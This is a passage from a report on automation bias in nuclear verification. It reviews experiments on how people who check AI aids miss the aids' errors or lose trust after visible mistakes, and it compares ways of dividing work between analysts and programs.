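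For ordinary images this loss hardly matters, because the aid finds so many Ts that people would otherwise overlook. A state that is hiding something is a different problem, since it would try to do what the program misses. If people confirm 99 per cent of the targets that the aid marks and find 52 per cent of those it doesn't, they do worse with the aid than without it once it misses more than about 53 per cent of the targets that matter:

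0.99 × 0.47 + 0.52 × 0.53 ≈ 0.74

An aid could easily pass that point for deliberately concealed activities while performing very well on everything else, so its average accuracy would not reveal the problem.

In three more experiments, the researchers varied the types of error and the instructions. A few easily spotted errors seem to keep people alert. When the aid was 90 per cent accurate, people correctly rejected 89 per cent of its false alarms if these made up two thirds of its errors, and 50 per cent if they made up one third. People also found more of the Ts the aid had missed when false alarms were common (44 per cent compared with 26), although that difference could be due to chance.

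Instructions also made some difference. Participants whose only extra instruction was to classify every image correctly found an average of 26 per cent of the Ts that the aid missed. Those warned that the aid might miss a T found about 31 per cent. Those told that images without a T were the most important found about 42 per cent, apparently because they checked more carefully that nothing was there. Supervisors may therefore do better to ask analysts to confirm that an image is clear than to remind them that software makes mistakes.

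### Cooling towers, and the difference expertise makes

Sandia's researchers also used a task closer to safeguards work. People decided whether photographs showed a cooling tower with the curved shape typical of large power stations. The distractors included smokestacks and windmills. The aid was 80 per cent accurate.

In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues compared how online participants and a small number of Sandia's nuclear fuel-cycle experts performed with a computer vision aid. Both groups benefited when the aid was right. When it was wrong, the online participants did worse than they had without it, but the experts did not.

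The novices struggled partly because they could not judge what was in the box. Anyone can check whether a marked shape in the letter task is a T, but someone who isn't sure what a cooling tower looks like may accept the box. Gastelum, Divis and colleagues (2021) reported in *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML* that participants were less accurate on photographs without a cooling tower when they had the aid.

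This is encouraging for agencies that employ specialists, but the expert group was small and cooling towers are easy for specialists to recognise. Gastelum and colleagues expect safeguards experts to behave more like novices when they assess unfamiliar equipment. That is a serious limitation, because people most want a human reviewer for unfamiliar cases.

Another Sandia study, *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023), tested how automated suggestions affect the review of documents for classified information, a job that technical experts do. Accurate suggestions could improve performance, but Stites and colleagues warned that inaccurate ones could make analysts' decisions worse.

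The letter experiments probably get the direction of these effects right, but an agency should not use their percentages to predict its own analysts' performance. The volunteers earned two dollars each and received no feedback, while professional analysts know much more and have better reasons to be careful. The volunteers' commitment also affected the results a great deal. With the same images and the same 90 per cent accurate aid, people with a record of high-quality work found 52 per cent of the Ts the aid missed, compared with 30 per cent for people without such a record.

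The experiments were easier than real work in one respect, though, because 60 per cent of the images contained a target. An inspector might review footage for a career without seeing a diversion, and nobody can stay as alert for something that rare as for a T in more than half the images.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in national security. The participants, 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary.

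Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and could not see some or all of the identifying features. After most answers, they received advice from either an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

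People changed 23 per cent of their answers. Advice that is right half the time will contradict about half of all first answers, so if people changed their answers only when the adviser disagreed, they gave way in nearly half of those cases. Designers of verification work therefore can't assume that people who commit to an answer before seeing the machine's will stick to it.

The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the result for the least knowledgeable as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a program's advice even when the evidence favours it. People with a little knowledge seemed the most likely to rely on the program too much. The figure for the most knowledgeable is uncertain because very few people scored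 that high. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both questions about AI completely right.

Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias because it includes people who rightly took good advice. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who takes advice than of who takes it when they shouldn't.

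Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for the relatively junior military personnel who identify aircraft. That's reasonable for their task, but it doesn't extend to a seismologist with years of experience at particular stations, whose initial answer would be far better than a member of the public's.

### Clinicians, pilots and cadets

Medicine has produced more experiments with trained professionals. Stein describes a randomised study in which clinicians from 13 American states diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while deliberately biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI also explained its answers, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two declines was not statistically significant.

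If the AI gave accurate advice at least three times out of four, those figures would roughly balance or favour using it, so they don't show that AI does more harm than good in medicine. But the clinicians followed bad advice even without ordinary time pressure, and the explanations did little to prevent this. An agency that plans to rely on explanations should test whether they help its own analysts catch more errors.

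Asking analysts whether they would overrule a faulty program is not enough to establish that they would. Stein cites a simulator study of pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert. When the alert came, they complied with it.

Training can reduce automation bias. According to Stein, pilots learn more from practising with deliberate automation failures than from being warned about them, although some bias remains. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) studied accidents with cars, airliners and air-defence systems, and recommend combining training, design and procedures. Horowitz saw a recent study of American cadets as a sign that training could reduce automation bias, but told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

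### Losing trust after a visible mistake

People can also trust a program too little. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which trust fell more after a wrong recommendation than it rose after a right one. If one error undoes the trust built by several successes, an analyst may stop relying on a program that is usually right, especially if its mistakes are obvious to an expert.

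Iuzzolino and colleagues tested a related effect with active learning, which some safeguards surveillance tools use. Participants saw 25 images with a simulated program's classifications, then judged how far to trust it on other images. Those who had seen only images the program classified with high confidence later changed fewer of its labels and trusted it more.

Active learning normally asks people to label the images the program is least sure how to classify. This makes training efficient, but an inspector who helps to train a tool this way will mostly see it handle difficult images, and may trust it less than its performance on ordinary footage deserves. Showing inspectors only easy images could make them trust it too much. A random set of results after training would give them a more accurate impression.

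These findings have conflicting implications for the designers of verification software. Gastelum and colleagues recommend settings that produce more false alarms and fewer misses, because finding a missed target requires a new search. The right balance depends on how many alarms analysts have time to check, so an agency has to find it by testing the program and the analysts together.

### Three ways to divide the work

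How much people contribute also depends on the order in which they and the program work. The program can propose answers for a person to accept or reject, a person can work first and have the program check the result, or the program can act alone while a person audits some of its decisions.

In an illustrative set of 10,000 images, 100 are relevant. The program flags 90 of those 100 and 500 others by mistake. A person working alone finds 74 of the 100 and spends five seconds on each image, as in the letter task. When shown the program's output, the person confirms 99 per cent of the relevant images it flagged and, if they search the rest, finds 52 per cent of those it missed.

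| Arrangement | Error it prevents | Error it invites | Relevant images found | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program proposes, person checks only the flagged images | False alarms | Misses that nobody ever sees | 89 | 50 minutes |
| Program proposes, person also searches the rest | False alarms and some misses | A hasty search where the program found nothing | 94 | 14 hours |
| Person works first, program checks | Misses caused by tiredness or by following the program | Giving up a correct finding because the program disagrees | 97 | Nearly 15 hours |
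| Program acts, person audits one in 20 of the discarded images | Delay and backlogs | False alarms that take effect and misses that go unnoticed | 90 | 40 minutes |

When relevant images are rare, the program flags very few, so it can save a lot of time only if the person doesn't search the unflagged ones. In the example, the person finds five more relevant images by working 13 more hours. An agency might reasonably skip that extra work for routine footage but still want it for a plant it has reason to suspect.

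The IDC's current routine is closest to the second row, because analysts correct the automatic list and then look for events it missed. The surveillance tool that Euratom is deploying is closer to the first row, because it is meant to reduce the number of events that inspectors see.

Letting a person search first gives the best result because the program does not influence their search, but it also takes the most human effort. In *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools In The International Nuclear Safeguards Domain*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues consider it infeasible for people to review all the potentially relevant safeguards information without algorithms.

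The advantage can disappear if people defer to the program afterwards. In the example, the person alone found about seven of the 97 images. If the person withdrew half of those findings because the program disagreed, as Horowitz and Kahn's participants might have done, the total would fall to about 93. A sensible rule would let the program add to the person's list but require a second person to agree before anyone removed a finding.

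Auditing takes little work but would not reliably show whether the program was missing things. The program in the example misses ten relevant images, and an audit of one in 20 discarded images has only about a 31 per cent chance of catching any of them. Managers could get better information by secretly adding test images with known answers. Relying on audits also seems to conflict with the test-ban treaty's requirement for human analysis, at least for the reviewed bulletin. It is better suited to decisions that are easy to reverse, such as which documents an analyst reads first.

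An agency can also combine the arrangements. An IDC analyst could examine one randomly chosen hour of data each day before seeing any automatic list. At the usual rate, this would cover about 1,400 events a year and take roughly 4 per cent of the full workload. Comparing the results with the ordinary bulletin would show whether analysts overlook certain events because the program missed them. This practice would also help analysts keep the skills they need when the program is wrong.

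### Hours for an analyst, minutes for a warning officer

Much of the public debate about AI and nuclear weapons concerns command and early warning, where a mistake could start a war. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists the risks that people associate with AI in this area, including miscalculation by machines, accidents, the speed of warfare, and the loss of chances for a person to stop an escalation. Only some of these concerns apply to verification.

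The biggest difference is time. A missile-warning officer has to judge an alarm before the missiles arrive, so waiting for more evidence may mean losing the chance to respond. Rauf warned that if an AI system mistook a sensor fault for an attack, the time to correct the error could shrink "from minutes to seconds".

Verification analysts usually study past events. The recordings are kept, and more evidence, such as radioactive gas, may arrive weeks later. The IDC has about two days to issue its reviewed bulletin, and a decision on an inspection can take several more days. Some work is more urgent, such as reviewing surveillance footage that inspectors need to check almost in real time, but hardly any verification work has to be finished within minutes.

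Alice Saltini argues for a moratorium on neural networks in critical nuclear command systems. In her scenario, set in 2029, a warning system with a perfect record reports a Chinese missile attack that isn't happening. An operator assesses the warning but has no time to verify it, and the United States launches a counterattack. Human review fails because the operator has only the machine's output to go on. An IDC analyst who receives a false event, by contrast, can open the recordings, measure the arrivals again and ask other stations for data.

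The argument that people can't keep up with the machine is therefore weak for verification. So is the argument that an error would be irreversible, because the IDC can correct a bulletin, although a government may find it hard to withdraw an accusation. After the false alert over the Kara Sea in 1997, the CIA took about 11 weeks to release its finding that the event was not nuclear.

Saltini's other objections apply to both fields. She points out that neural networks are hard to interpret, an adversary could tamper with the training data, and developers would have to rely largely on artificial examples because real ones are scarce. More time helps an analyst check a doubtful result, but it does not supply the missing examples or show that nobody has interfered with the program.

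Early warning and verification also differ in the errors people fear most. In early warning, the main purpose of human control is to stop a false alarm from causing a launch, and a person can do that by refusing to act. In verification, missing a secret test may be just as bad as reporting one that never happened. A person who only approves or rejects alarms can't catch a missed test, so a verification agency also needs people who search for events the program missed.

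Reviewers who have more time may not use it. Stein accepts that slow review reduces the pressure to make quick, intuitive judgements and gives several people a chance to catch an error. But he warns that over months or years reviewers may get used to a reliable program, treat the absence of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong, and lose the skill to do the work themselves. Most of his evidence comes from medicine, aviation and the military, and he acknowledges that little direct evidence exists from slow nuclear reviews.

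Horowitz and Kahn's participants had at most ten seconds for each answer, and Sandia's volunteers typically spent about five seconds on an image when they had no aid. Those conditions resemble early warning more than the work of an analyst who has two days and the original recordings. An experiment lasting several weeks, with practising analysts, real recordings and a few planted errors, would provide much better evidence of how well human review works in verification.
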